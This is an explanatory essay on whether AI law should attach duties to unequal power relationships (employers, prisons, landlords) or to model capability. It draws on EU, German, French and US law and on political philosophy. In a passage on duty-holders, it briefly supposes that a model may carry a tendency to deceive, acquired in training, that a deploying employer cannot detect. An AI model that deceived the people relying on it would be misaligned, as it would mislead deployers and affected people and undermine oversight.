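# Regulating AI by power relationship or by capability

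## What does it mean to regulate AI by relationship or by capability?

Laws on artificial intelligence differ in their trigger, the fact that makes a legal duty apply. Some apply when one party holds power over another, as an employer does over a worker or a prison over a prisoner. Others apply when a model is highly capable, regardless of who uses it. The choice of trigger largely determines which harms a law reaches and who must address them.

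*Relationship-based regulation* consists of rules that apply because the user of an AI system holds power over the person affected, whatever the system can do. Holding power here means being able to impose decisions that the other party cannot easily refuse, escape or contest. For example, a duty on employers to consult staff before monitoring them applies whether they use a punch clock or a language model. *Capability-based regulation* consists of rules that apply because a model can do certain things, or because lawmakers presume that it can from the way its developer trained it. For example, a duty to test every model above a certain size before release applies whatever people later use the model for.

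The distinction mattered less when each AI product did one job. A program that sorted CVs did nothing else, so a law could name the tool, the task and the people at risk in one phrase. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model may now run inside a recruiter's software, a school's tutoring service and a police force's filing system, so a law that names the model no longer specifies the task or the people at risk.

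The two approaches start from different premises about where the danger lies. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a work on the ethics of power, focuses on people using AI to exercise power over others, and a central question is whether they should hold that power at all. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) locates the risk in the model, because many capabilities are dual-use, meaning the same skill can serve good or bad ends. Both premises can be true, and the dispute is over which one the law should build on.

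### Trigger, duty and duty-holder

The conditions under which a law applies are easy to confuse with what it requires and of whom. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes what a regulation covers, whom it covers, and where and when it applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also distinguish a law's trigger from its substance, which is what people must do once the law applies to them.

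California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used computation as its trigger. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a later amendment also required a training cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had a duty to write a safety plan and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the attorney general could have sued them for damages.

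Lawmakers can combine a trigger based on one model with duties that cover the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any company that had trained a single model above the 10^26 threshold. It would then govern the company's conduct as a whole, including how it vets staff and guards its technical secrets, so most of the duties would be unrelated to that model.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, supplies the usual names for the parties. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses a system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. So a software firm that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and the company that buys it is a deployer. A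 rejected candidate is an *affected person*, meaning that someone else uses the system's output about her, and she typically had no say in building or choosing the system.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer who gives a general-purpose system a new and sensitive purpose may take on the provider's obligations.

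### Use and entity as triggers

Two other kinds of trigger come up constantly in the debate, and both overlap with the pair already described.

*Use-based regulation* applies to systems that serve a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It is formally a separate approach, but in practice a list of uses is often a list of relationships. The EU AI Act imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, and a system can fall into that category because of its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In most of these areas, one party has power over another, as a school does over its students or a border authority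 over asylum seekers. Critical infrastructure is an exception, because a faulty controller at a waterworks endangers people without anyone exercising authority over them.

The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page, a set of worked examples, justifies the law-enforcement category by the "significant degree of power imbalance" in what police and similar authorities do. But the category matches that imbalance only loosely, because it covers only the listed purposes, however unequal the parties are. Customs officers fall under it when they investigate smuggling as a crime but not when they carry out routine compliance checks, though an importer faces the same officials either way.

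*Entity-based regulation* applies to companies based on characteristics such as their size or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for the most advanced AI, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable models. They argue that companies change more slowly than models do, and that American regulators have long supervised banks and insurers this way. Research spending is a rough proxy for capability, much as a listed use is a proxy for a power relationship, and both proxies are easier to observe than what lawmakers care about.

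Capability-based rules need observable stand-ins too. A rule can refer to capability directly by using what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls capability thresholds, which are predefined abilities at which a developer must add safety measures. By 2024, three leading AI companies had adopted such thresholds as internal policy, but no regulator had. The common alternative is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two reasons for using compute: among models of the same type, it correlates strongly with capability, and regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends these thresholds only as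 an initial filter. It argues that crossing one should lead to notification and closer testing, and that the test results should then inform which precautions a developer takes.

These four types are analytical categories, and few laws fit only one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing describes a law that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, was use-based because it covered AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services, but it also had an entity-based exemption for small businesses that only used such systems.

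### One model, four users

Suppose one language model has four users. A job applicant asks it to improve her CV. An employer has it rank incoming CVs. A prison officer has it summarise detainees' phone calls. Someone unknown to the company and the other users asks it to search the company's software for security flaws. The table shows which rules apply, using the EU's list as the example of use-based regulation and assuming the model is powerful enough to cross a capability threshold.

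| User | Relationship-based rule | Use-based rule (EU list) | Capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant improving a CV | No | No | Yes, on the developer |
| Employer ranking CVs | Yes, on the employer | Yes, on provider and employer | Yes, on the developer |
| Prison officer summarising calls | Yes, on the prison | Probably not, for a plain summary | Yes, on the developer |
| Stranger looking for software flaws | No | No | Yes, on the developer |

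The last column is the same in every row because a capability rule applies to the model that all four people share. The developer's obligations don't depend on whether a request comes from the applicant or the prison. An entity-based rule would produce an identical column.

The European Commission's *Employment* page in effect applies a relationship test to a list of uses, classifying similar software differently depending on who is in charge. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV is not high-risk, since the candidate starts and manages the process "outside of the potential employer's control". A tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk, even if the recruiters are free to override it, though both tools may compare a person with a job description in much the same way. Software that suggests suitable vacancies to a job-seeker is outside the high-risk list when the job-seeker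 runs it, but inside when an employment agency runs it to match people to posts, although the technical task is almost the same.

The two approaches give different results for a prison officer who uses AI to monitor calls. This is already common in the United States, where many of the large prison phone companies include AI call monitoring by default, according to The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice. Scripps News reported that one of them, Securus, has built a model from years of prisoners' texts, phone calls and video calls to detect signs of planned crime. European law does not govern those American services, but the EU list shows how a capability-based rule would treat the same practice. A prison counts as a law enforcement authority under the Act, whose definition includes carrying out criminal penalties. The list covers software that predicts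 whether a prisoner will reoffend, but generally not software that transcribes interviews and marks changes in tone without judging truthfulness. A tool that only summarises calls is much more like the transcription software, so the list probably wouldn't cover it, at least until an officer used it to pick out likely suspects. A relationship-based rule would cover the summarising tool from the start because it applies whenever someone is in custody, and a detainee cannot switch to another phone company whether the software summarises her calls or scores them.

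A stranger who asks an AI model to find flaws in a company's software has no relationship with that company, so a rule about employers or prisons doesn't apply. Criminal law forbids breaking into the company's systems, but it generally applies only after someone has tried. The search itself isn't necessarily harmful, since the company's own security team might make the same request. A capability rule can apply earlier, by requiring the developer to assess how well the model finds flaws and to take precautions before the stranger uses it.

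### Five tests

Schuett derived requirements for legal definitions from EU and American constitutional principles and from good drafting practice. A definition should include the cases that need regulation and exclude those that don't, people should be able to tell without great effort whether something falls under it, and it should accommodate technical progress. Three tests for comparing triggers come from these requirements, and two more concern the party who must comply with a rule and the person it is meant to protect.

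The first thing to compare is coverage, meaning which harms a trigger brings within the law's reach and which it leaves out. The prison and the stranger are the two extreme cases. Coverage can also be too wide. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the Texas bill defined a regulated decision so broadly that an employer might have had to complete an impact assessment just for using a chatbot to help draft a job description.

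A trigger also has to keep working as technology changes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many of the leading models of the time at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. This is partly because such models improve when they have more computing time to work on an answer, which a count of training operations misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews several proposals to replace or supplement compute with direct measures of capability, including one that would sort general-purpose models by their performance in four cognitive domains. Lists of uses also become outdated, since legislators must foresee the uses. Custody and employment are much older and change slowly, which is an advantage of relationship triggers, though it doesn't help with the stranger.

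Each kind of trigger can be evaded in its own way. A developer can keep a training run just under a compute threshold, or split its research budget among subsidiaries to stay below a spending limit, though courts and bank regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them. Companies can also avoid a rule by relabelling what they do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses one model to speed up the building of the next, which it can call research even though the model is in practical operation. The paper proposes basing obligations on what systems do, whatever the organisation calls them. The European Commission takes a similar line on intended purpose, and its draft guidelines would not let a provider avoid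 the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. Relationship triggers have the same weakness, as in labour disputes where a company describes its workers as independent contractors.

A law with a sensible trigger can still fail if it places a duty on someone unable to fulfil it. An employer that buys access to a language model to rank job applicants can decide who reads the rankings and whether a rejected applicant may appeal. But it can do very little about a tendency to deceive that arose while the developer was training the model, and it may not be able to detect one. The developer can test and alter the model but ordinarily does not know how a given employer treats a given applicant.

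The remaining test is whether the affected person gets a remedy, such as an explanation, a correction, compensation, or a new decision. Much recent AI law is risk regulation, which tries to reduce harm across a population, often through an expert agency, and pays less attention to remedies for individuals. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a Lawfare paper by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, adds that risk regulation starts from a decision to use the technology and improve it, which tends to push aside the question of whether to use it at all. A safety plan filed with a regulator does not give the applicant at the bottom of the employer's ranking another chance at the job. But the same plan may be the only protection for the company whose software the stranger is searching for weaknesses, because the company may have nobody to sue if an unidentified intruder copies its customer records.

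## When is a relationship unequal enough to need its own rules?

Almost every relationship is unequal in some respect. A supermarket knows far more about its prices and suppliers than a shopper does, but nobody proposes that it consult shoppers before changing its stock-control software. Relationship-based regulation therefore needs a way to tell ordinary inequality from the kind that justifies special duties. Most of the ideas for doing this come from an economist and two philosophers, none of whom was writing about AI.

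### Exit, voice and the doorkeeper

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a government can leave, which he called exit, or press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit needs no coordination, because each shopper can switch supermarkets alone, and if enough do, the manager sees sales fall. Voice often needs coordination, because a school can ignore one complaining parent more easily than fifty.

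Exit can also weaken voice. When the parents who complain most move their children to private schools, the public school loses its critics, and officials may welcome having fewer complaints. Hirschman thought organisations responded best under either strong competition or a near-monopoly whose members had built channels for complaint, and worse in between. If three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, a driver who switches brands doesn't get a safer car, and none of the three has much reason to improve.

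Some political scientists have since built formal models in which voice has no force unless the speaker can credibly threaten to leave. But those models don't cover how people come to organise, and having no way out can push them to do so. A dictator who multiplies the price of water risks an uprising because nobody can do without water. Being unable to leave makes people easier to exploit, but the other side's power also depends on whether those people can act together.

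Hirschman studied what people do once things have got worse, while the philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, looks at their position before anything has gone wrong. For Pettit, a person is free only if nobody else controls her choices, however kindly. Isaiah Berlin had pictured a free person as someone facing open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. The person may walk through every door for years, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls this domination, and one of his modern examples is an employer who can legally dismiss staff at will. On this view, an employer who can read every message that staff send has power over them before reading any, so a rule that waits for proven misuse starts too late.

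*Does a Mugger Dominate?* points out that if the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, the concept becomes far too broad to describe the social reality. It proposes to separate domination from opportunistic power, such as a mugger's over a passer-by. Pettit accepts that some control rests on a temporary advantage and some on lasting asymmetries, which may come from poverty, illness, sexist or racist norms, or arrangements that give employers the upper hand in bargaining. He also treats domination as a matter of degree, which varies with how long the power lasts, what kinds of interference it allows, and how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to use it. Legislators should look for power that lasts and can be used with little difficulty or danger, and can leave cases like mugging to criminal law.

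### The employer as a government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies this view of freedom to work in *When the Market Was “Left”* and the lecture that follows it. She calls an authority a *private government* when it can give people orders and punish disobedience in some part of their lives, and treats its reasons as none of their business. "Private" here means closed to the people being governed, so a company can be a private government even if the state regulates it heavily.

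Her evidence is mostly American. Under employment at will, the default in the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason or none, which gives employers power over workers' lives outside work. In the early twentieth century, Ford's Sociological Department inspected workers' homes without warning, and workers had to keep clean houses and sober habits to qualify for the company's $5 daily wage. Much later, Penn State University threatened staff with a $100 monthly surcharge if they refused to fill in a health survey that asked about pregnancy plans and personal finances.

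The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have authority over their workers. On their account, an employer who tells a typist which letter to type is like a customer who tells a grocer which tuna to sell, because either side can end the relationship. Anderson replies that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Quitting often costs a worker more than being dismissed, since people who quit in the United States usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Managers can also punish workers in many ways short of dismissal, such as giving them worse hours, lower pay or more dangerous tasks.

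The reply depends on the factual claim that leaving is unrealistic for most people. The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* describes Anderson as holding that exit is viable "for only a small minority". The size of that minority varies by country and with the job market, and employers in much of Europe must give a reason for dismissal. Anderson herself concedes that private governments are weaker than states and that most employers use only part of their legal power. Her case rests on the insecurity of workers who depend on that restraint, the same problem Pettit illustrates with his doorkeeper. Labour lawyers since Otto Kahn-Freund have given a similar justification for their field, as a counterweight to unequal bargaining power.

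### Four questions

Anderson names four ways to protect people under any kind of government: exit, the rule of law, constitutional rights and voice. For the person on the weaker side, these become questions of whether she can leave, see how the decision is made, contest it and act with others.

A person can leave a relationship, in the relevant sense, if she would not lose something she cannot readily replace, such as an income, a home or a half-finished degree, and if there is somewhere different to go. She can see how a decision is made if she knows the rules in advance and, where software is involved, knows that it played a part and what it took into account. She can contest a decision if someone has the authority to change it and she has grounds that this person must respect. A right to appeal a dismissal is worth little if the employer may dismiss for any reason, because the worker has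 no grounds for an appeal. She can act with others if a union, works council, tenants' association or similar arrangement lets people complain together without each taking the risk alone.

Whether the weaker party can leave matters most, because the other three protections largely make up for being unable to leave. The answers therefore do not add up to a score. A hotel guest can go elsewhere, so she has little need for an appeals procedure. A prisoner cannot leave, which is one reason states owe detained people duties that hotels do not owe their guests.

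The questions are also about the typical person in a relationship, even though some people will do better. Anderson makes this point with coverture, the old legal regime under which a woman lost the right to own property and make contracts when she married. If the law had kept coverture but allowed divorce at will and prenuptial agreements, a lucky few women would have negotiated their way out, and the rest would have remained under their husbands' authority. Coverture would not have been justified as the default just because some women could escape it.

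### An engineer, a courier, a student and a tenant

Four cases show how the questions work and where they give awkward answers.

A software engineer whom several firms want to hire can leave easily, which gives her a good deal of leverage over everything else. She may not know how her employer's software rates her work, but she can ask, and a manager who fears losing her will probably answer. However, she may be unable to leave, even if she is in demand, if she has signed a non-compete clause, which bars her from working for rivals for a period of years. Anderson reports that nearly half of employees in technical professions had signed such clauses, though California refuses to enforce them. Without one, she barely needs special rules, but any law that protects employees as a class will protect her too. This is somewhat wasteful, but less wasteful than asking every employer to work out which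 of its staff are sought after this year.

A courier who works for three delivery apps can switch one off and open another, but he is still in Hirschman's bad middle. If all three apps allocate jobs by similar ratings and pay by similar formulas, changing apps gets him nothing better, and he may lose the good ratings he has earned. Couriers also find it harder to organise when they keep moving between apps. He probably can't see why an app offered a job to someone else, and if it closes his account, there may be nobody with the power to reopen it. A rule based only on how many apps he uses would put him in the wrong category, because he has three exits but fails the other questions.

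An adult student can leave her university, but she loses more by leaving each term, because she has put in more fees and more years. She often has some protection, since universities publish marking criteria, run appeals panels and have student unions. The inequality depends on the particular decision as much as on the relationship as a whole. The university has great power over her when it uses software to accuse her of cheating, and hardly any when it uses similar software to recommend library books. A sensible rule would cover marking, discipline and admission.

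The tenant is the hardest of the four to classify. Where flats are plentiful and the law limits evictions, she can move if the landlord's software treats her badly, and she can go to court if it leads to an eviction notice. In a city with few vacancies and weak tenancy law, she has the same legal status, but her landlord is much closer to Anderson's private government. An applicant rejected by a screening program never becomes a tenant, so she has no contract to leave, no fellow tenants to organise with, and quite possibly no idea that software was involved. Unless a relationship rule also covers applicants, it misses the most important decision, which is whether she gets the flat.

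### Vulnerable to whom?

None of these four people belongs to a group that most readers would call vulnerable. The word appears throughout European law on data and AI, and its two meanings lead to different rules. It can describe a trait of certain people, such as old age or disability, or a person's position in relation to someone else.

*Vulnerable data subjects* (Malgieri and Niklas, 2020) examines how EU law treats vulnerability. Lists of vulnerable groups are common, and they differ by subject. A regulation on vehicle noise counts blind pedestrians, cyclists and children as vulnerable, while employment directives name pregnant workers, migrants and domestic workers. Critics say such lists stigmatise the people on them. Other theorists, notably the legal scholar Martha Fineman, treat vulnerability as part of being human, which avoids the stigma but gives a regulator no way to set priorities.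 Malgieri and Niklas prefer the approach of the bioethicist Florencia Luna, in which everyone is potentially vulnerable but circumstances add layers of vulnerability, which institutions can often remove.

They also find that the EU's data protection authorities treated a power imbalance as the key factor in deciding who is vulnerable. The authorities' examples included children, patients, asylum seekers and employees, as well as anyone else in an unequal relationship with the organisation using their data. Including employees matters because a healthy 35-year-old warehouse worker belongs to no fragile group but is still vulnerable in relation to his employer. Most lists of vulnerable groups would also include an elderly judge, even though she holds great power in her own courtroom.

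More recent work focuses on the relationship. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how very large online platforms affect people's rights, builds on Rebrean and Malgieri's *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025). It defines vulnerability as a heightened risk to fundamental rights that comes from "power-imbalanced dependencies". A person's own resilience and the surrounding structures can raise or lower that risk. The AI Act is less consistent. Galli and Novelli's *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (2024) argues that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain groups. The Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities lists age, disability and social or economic situation. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Oxford University Press, observes that this list leaves out employees. Article 7, however, does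 refer to an imbalance of power.

A person's traits still matter on the relational view because they change the answers to the four questions. A tenant who cannot read the language of her lease will find it harder to see how the landlord reached a decision and to contest it. Rules can therefore impose a duty because of the relationship and adapt it to the person's circumstances, for instance by requiring an explanation she can understand.

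Some scholars doubt that any legal definition will work. One contribution to the website Transformative Private Law describes vulnerability as a loose umbrella term that offers little guidance for interpretation or enforcement. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) warns that writing the concept into law reduces it to checklists, citing EU research funding forms that ask applicants whether they will work with "vulnerable participants". The four questions are more specific, since each asks about something a court could check, but a careless employer could tick through them just as quickly.

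### A rule that already works this way

European data protection law has for years treated consent differently in unequal relationships. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides how to use personal data (the controller) needs a legal ground for using them. One such ground is the consent of the person the data describe (the data subject), which counts only if freely given. Recital 43, part of the preamble that guides how courts and regulators read the law, says consent should not be a valid ground where there is a "clear imbalance between the data subject and the controller", particularly if the controller is a public authority.

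The official guidance extends the point to employers. Malgieri and Niklas report that, under this guidance, consent is valid only if the person has a real choice and runs no risk of deception, intimidation, coercion or significant negative consequences by refusing. For example, if an employer asks staff to agree to software that scores the tone of their emails, few will refuse when they think it might count against them, so their signatures are weak evidence that they agreed freely. The rule applies however well the software works, and would apply equally to a manager who read the emails himself. An employee could still validly consent to something she can refuse without risk, such as appearing in a photograph for the company newsletter.

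An employer who cannot rely on consent may be able to rely on another ground, such as its legitimate interests. It must then weigh those interests against the effect on the person. Under the authorities' guidance, it should consider the balance of power when doing so, including whether the person is an employee, a student or a patient. The imbalance therefore counts a second time, but the employer may still pass this test and go on scoring emails. The consent rule stops employers from treating a signature as permission, but it doesn't settle whether the practice itself is acceptable.

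Malgieri and Niklas would apply the rule only to people whose position or circumstances impair the decision itself. Someone at high risk of discrimination may still be fully able to say no, and a requirement to ask first protects her. The authorities took that view when they advised organisations to obtain consent, in principle, before reusing health data or data about vulnerable people for a new purpose.

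### The argument, premise by premise

The consent rule shows that a law can use unequal power as its trigger. The argument that AI law should do the same has three premises: AI does harm when somebody can impose a decision based on its output, that ability comes more from the person's position than from the tool, and positions are easier to observe than capabilities and change more slowly. If all three are true, legislators should attach duties to positions.

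*The harm an error does depends on whether someone can impose the decision.* Pauline Kim's *AI and Inequality* (2022) compares a junk-mail filter with a program that screens job applicants. When the filter makes a mistake, the user can retrieve the message from her junk folder. An applicant whom the screening program wrongly rejects loses the job, because the employer controls the decision and she cannot reverse it. The employer will never learn that she would have been good at the job, because it did not hire her.

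One objection to regulating AI by power relationship is that it misses a stranger who uses AI to look for software flaws, because the stranger has no position of power over the company at risk. The only good reply is to limit the approach to decisions about people. Kim's work also suggests that decisions within a relationship can harm people outside it. If a lender's software concentrates mortgage refusals in one neighbourhood, the whole area declines, including the homes of people who never applied for a loan. A duty on the lender to check for such patterns would help these people, but a right to contest individual refusals would not.

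A stronger party's ability to act against a weaker party's interests comes more from its position than from its tools. Kim's email example applies here too. A commercial provider that filters out spam does what its users want. An employer, however, could use screening software to look for signs that staff are organising a union or reporting wrongdoing, and its power over them would let it act against their interests. Ford policed its workers' drinking and diets without any software.

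However, Kim also argues that AI tools tend to strengthen whichever party is already dominant. A manager can read a few dozen emails a day, whereas software can read everyone's, unnoticed and at little cost. The software matters because it makes the employer more powerful, but it does so by increasing power the employer already had. If the staff used the same program on their manager's emails, they still could not dismiss him. Relationship rules can take account of this by demanding more of the employer as its reach grows, while keeping employment as the trigger.

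This reply does not answer Galli and Novelli's argument that vulnerability is inherent in every interaction between people and AI, and that its degree depends on how the system is designed. If they are right, a persuasive chatbot could make a user dependent on it with no employer, landlord or teacher involved. The user could be said to have a relationship with the chatbot's provider, but no contract or register would show how dependent she had become, and the model's capability would partly explain her dependence. The premise is much stronger for old institutions than for new products.

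*People's positions in a relationship are easier to observe than a model's capabilities, and they change more slowly.* Employment contracts, leases and university enrolments are on record, whereas a model's capabilities have to be tested and may differ in the next version. The history of employment suggests how slowly positions change. Anderson recounts that the traditional law of master and servant bound workers to an employer for a year and made them forfeit their accrued wages if they left early. Workers took much of the nineteenth century to escape those terms.

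The courier and the tenant count against this premise, because the power behind their legal labels is harder to find than the labels themselves. Pettit admits that judging how dominated someone is, choice by choice, is complex. Liu (2024), in *Digital Vulnerability*, adds that EU law rests on assumptions about who the weaker party is, and that some of these may no longer hold as digitalisation widens the gaps. Pettit avoids measuring each choice by asking whether people have the secure status of free persons. Legislators can similarly presume that employees, pupils and tenants are in an unequal position, accept that the presumption will be wrong about some engineers, and keep the four questions for people like the courier, whose label is in dispute.

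## How does labour law control an employer's tools without ranking them?

Legislators who presume that employees are in an unequal position are following a founding idea of labour law. The legal scholar Otto Kahn-Freund gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Labour and the Law* (1972), where he wrote that the main object of the field had always been "to be a countervailing force to counteract the inequality of bargaining power".

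Kahn-Freund thought the inequality between employer and worker lay in the employment relationship itself, so a kind employer did not remove it. He said a worker who takes a job alone performs "an act of submission", and the job is "a condition of subordination". The employment contract hides this, because on paper two equal parties have agreed on terms. He called law a secondary force in labour relations. He doubted that statutes alone could correct the imbalance and expected more from workers who organised and bargained with management. Much of the law on workplace technology likewise leaves the choice of tools to the two sides and gives the workers' side a say in it.

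### From subordination to a say over the tool

Labour law controls workplace software by regulating the employer who uses it. Suppose a warehouse gives its pickers handheld scanners that set a target time for each item and report anyone who falls behind. A labour court would start by asking whether a picker works under the warehouse's direction, rather than by examining the scanner. It would look at who sets her hours, who tells her how to do the job and who can discipline her. Lawyers call working under this kind of direction subordination, and it normally makes her an employee whatever the wording of her contract.

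Once a picker is an employee, the warehouse owes her a minimum wage, rest breaks and, in most of Europe, a valid reason for dismissing her. EU safety law also requires employers to protect staff in every aspect related to work (Pape, 2026, *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament). If pickers injure their backs meeting the scanner's targets, the warehouse is responsible, just as it would be if a foreman with a stopwatch had set the same targets.

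A picker may be too afraid of losing her job to enforce any of this on her own. Labour law therefore adds collective rights, which let a union or an elected staff body demand information, give an opinion or withhold agreement before the employer introduces scanners. These rights are the legal form of what Hirschman called voice.

None of these steps requires anyone to find out how advanced the scanner is. That may affect the outcome, since a scanner that times every movement is more likely to cause injury than one that counts boxes. But the warehouse's duties begin when it employs the picker, and they would apply even if it had no scanners.

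### Germany's co-determination over monitoring devices

Germany gives employees the strongest of these collective rights. Its Works Constitution Act of 1972 governs works councils, which the staff of a workplace elect to represent them separately from any union. Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council a right of co-determination, meaning that the employer needs its agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, either side can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the board's decision takes the place of an agreement. If the employer installs the device without either, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

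The works council can delay a device but not necessarily keep it out. Conciliation boards can approve monitoring software on conditions, for example that the employer deletes the logs after a month and does not use them to rank individuals. In practice, the council's right mainly leads to a written agreement on how the employer may use the tool.

In 1975, in a case about recorders that logged when machines ran and stood idle, the Federal Labour Court held that a device is "designed to monitor" if it is objectively suited to monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. An employer therefore cannot avoid the right by claiming to have bought the device for some other reason. In 2016 the court applied the provision to a company's Facebook page, because customers could post comments there about individual employees. In 2018 it applied the provision to attendance records in an Excel spreadsheet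 and refused to exempt trivial tools.

This history is good evidence that a relationship rule can survive technical change. Germany's parliament wrote the provision in the era of punch cards, and courts have extended it to social media without any new wording. The 1975 test does bring the device's capability back into the law, since someone has to decide whether it can record what a worker does. But even a spreadsheet meets the test, and any capability beyond that makes no legal difference. This breadth is also the main complaint against the provision. German employers' associations have long asked for a narrower version, because almost any modern office program logs who did what and when.

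Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act added references to AI to the country's labour law in 2021. Employers must now tell the works council when they plan to use AI in work processes. The council's existing rights over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also apply when AI helped to write the guidelines. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law presumes that the council needs an outside expert, at the employer's expense. Previously, the council had to show that the expert was necessary, and employers could dispute this.

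None of the amendments defines AI or creates a new right to block it, so the council's power over an AI system still depends mostly on the 1972 provision. The right to an expert is a sensible way to account for a tool's capability within a rule based on the power relationship. Workers have no greater claim to a say over a complicated tool, but they find it harder to use the say they have, and elected warehouse staff can't be expected to work out alone what a language model does with their messages. The council's right to a say also covers only what the employer introduces, and a Hamburg court has applied that limit to ChatGPT when staff used it through private accounts.

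### Consultation in France

French employers must consult staff representatives about certain workplace tools but are not bound by their opinion. Companies with at least 11 employees must have an elected staff committee, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), which has full consultation rights once there are 50 employees. The employer must consult the committee before introducing new technology or any means of monitoring staff. It must also inform the committee in advance about recruitment methods and automated tools for managing personnel, so the rules also cover tools used on job applicants, who have no representatives of their own. The committee normally has a month to give an opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the employer pays most of the expert's fee.

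The right to be consulted has force because French courts can suspend tools that an employer introduces too early. In February 2025, a judge in Nanterre, outside Paris, ordered a company to suspend several new AI tools until it had finished consulting its committee, with a financial penalty for each breach. The company had let staff use the tools while the committee was still preparing its opinion, and described this as a pilot phase. The judge held that a pilot in which staff already worked with the tools was a first stage of introducing them. The judge did not need evidence that the tools were inaccurate or dangerous, because the company had broken the rule by starting before the consultation was over. Other French courts made similar orders later that year.

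A German works council can hold out for better terms, whereas a French committee can mostly cause delay. Delay gives the committee some leverage over a company with a launch date, and the expert's report may reveal problems that the employer wants to fix. But an employer that plans ahead can wait two months, receive a hostile opinion and introduce the same tool anyway. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers gain no real influence from hearing about a system shortly before it is installed. They want unions to bargain over the design of such systems as well as their introduction, which is close to what Kahn-Freund would have recommended.

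### The Platform Work Directive

German and French rules both assume a workplace with employees. Delivery and ride-hailing apps have neither in the usual sense, since couriers are scattered across a city and most apps treat them as freelancers. The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) in October 2024 to deal with this. About 43 million people in the EU work through such apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, an analysis by two Human Rights Watch staff (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

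The EU Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise paid work for customers through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor the people doing it or make decisions about them. It defines these systems by what they do. Automated monitoring systems are used to supervise or evaluate work electronically, and automated decision-making systems take or support decisions on matters such as job offers, pay, working time or closing an account. Neither definition mentions AI, so a five-line script that suspends a courier after three refusals is covered just like a language model that does the same. Aloisi and De Stefano contrast this with the EU AI Act, which does not cover management tools that fall outside its definition of AI.

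The directive begins with a presumption of employment. Where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This matters because the company has the records that show how the app treats a courier, while she rarely has access to them. But the presumption is weaker than the one the European Commission proposed in 2021, which listed five signs of control and applied when any two were present. Governments could not agree on the list, and the final text refers instead to direction and control under each country's own law. Countries also need not apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security proceedings.

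The law bans certain *uses of data*. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or her private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives. They may not collect data about her while she is neither working nor offering to work. They may not use her data to predict whether she will join a union or go on strike, or to infer things such as her ethnic origin, migration status, health or religion. They may not identify her by searching a database of faces, though they may check a selfie against her own stored photo. These bans apply from the start of recruitment. They are stricter than the consent rule in data protection law because they apply even if the worker agrees.

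The *transparency* rules require a platform to tell workers which automated systems it uses and what data go into them. For systems that make decisions, it must also disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, and its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. The platform must provide this information by the first working day, before significant changes, and at any time on request. Workers can also take their ratings to another service. That would help the courier with three apps, although another app doesn't have to give his old ratings any weight.

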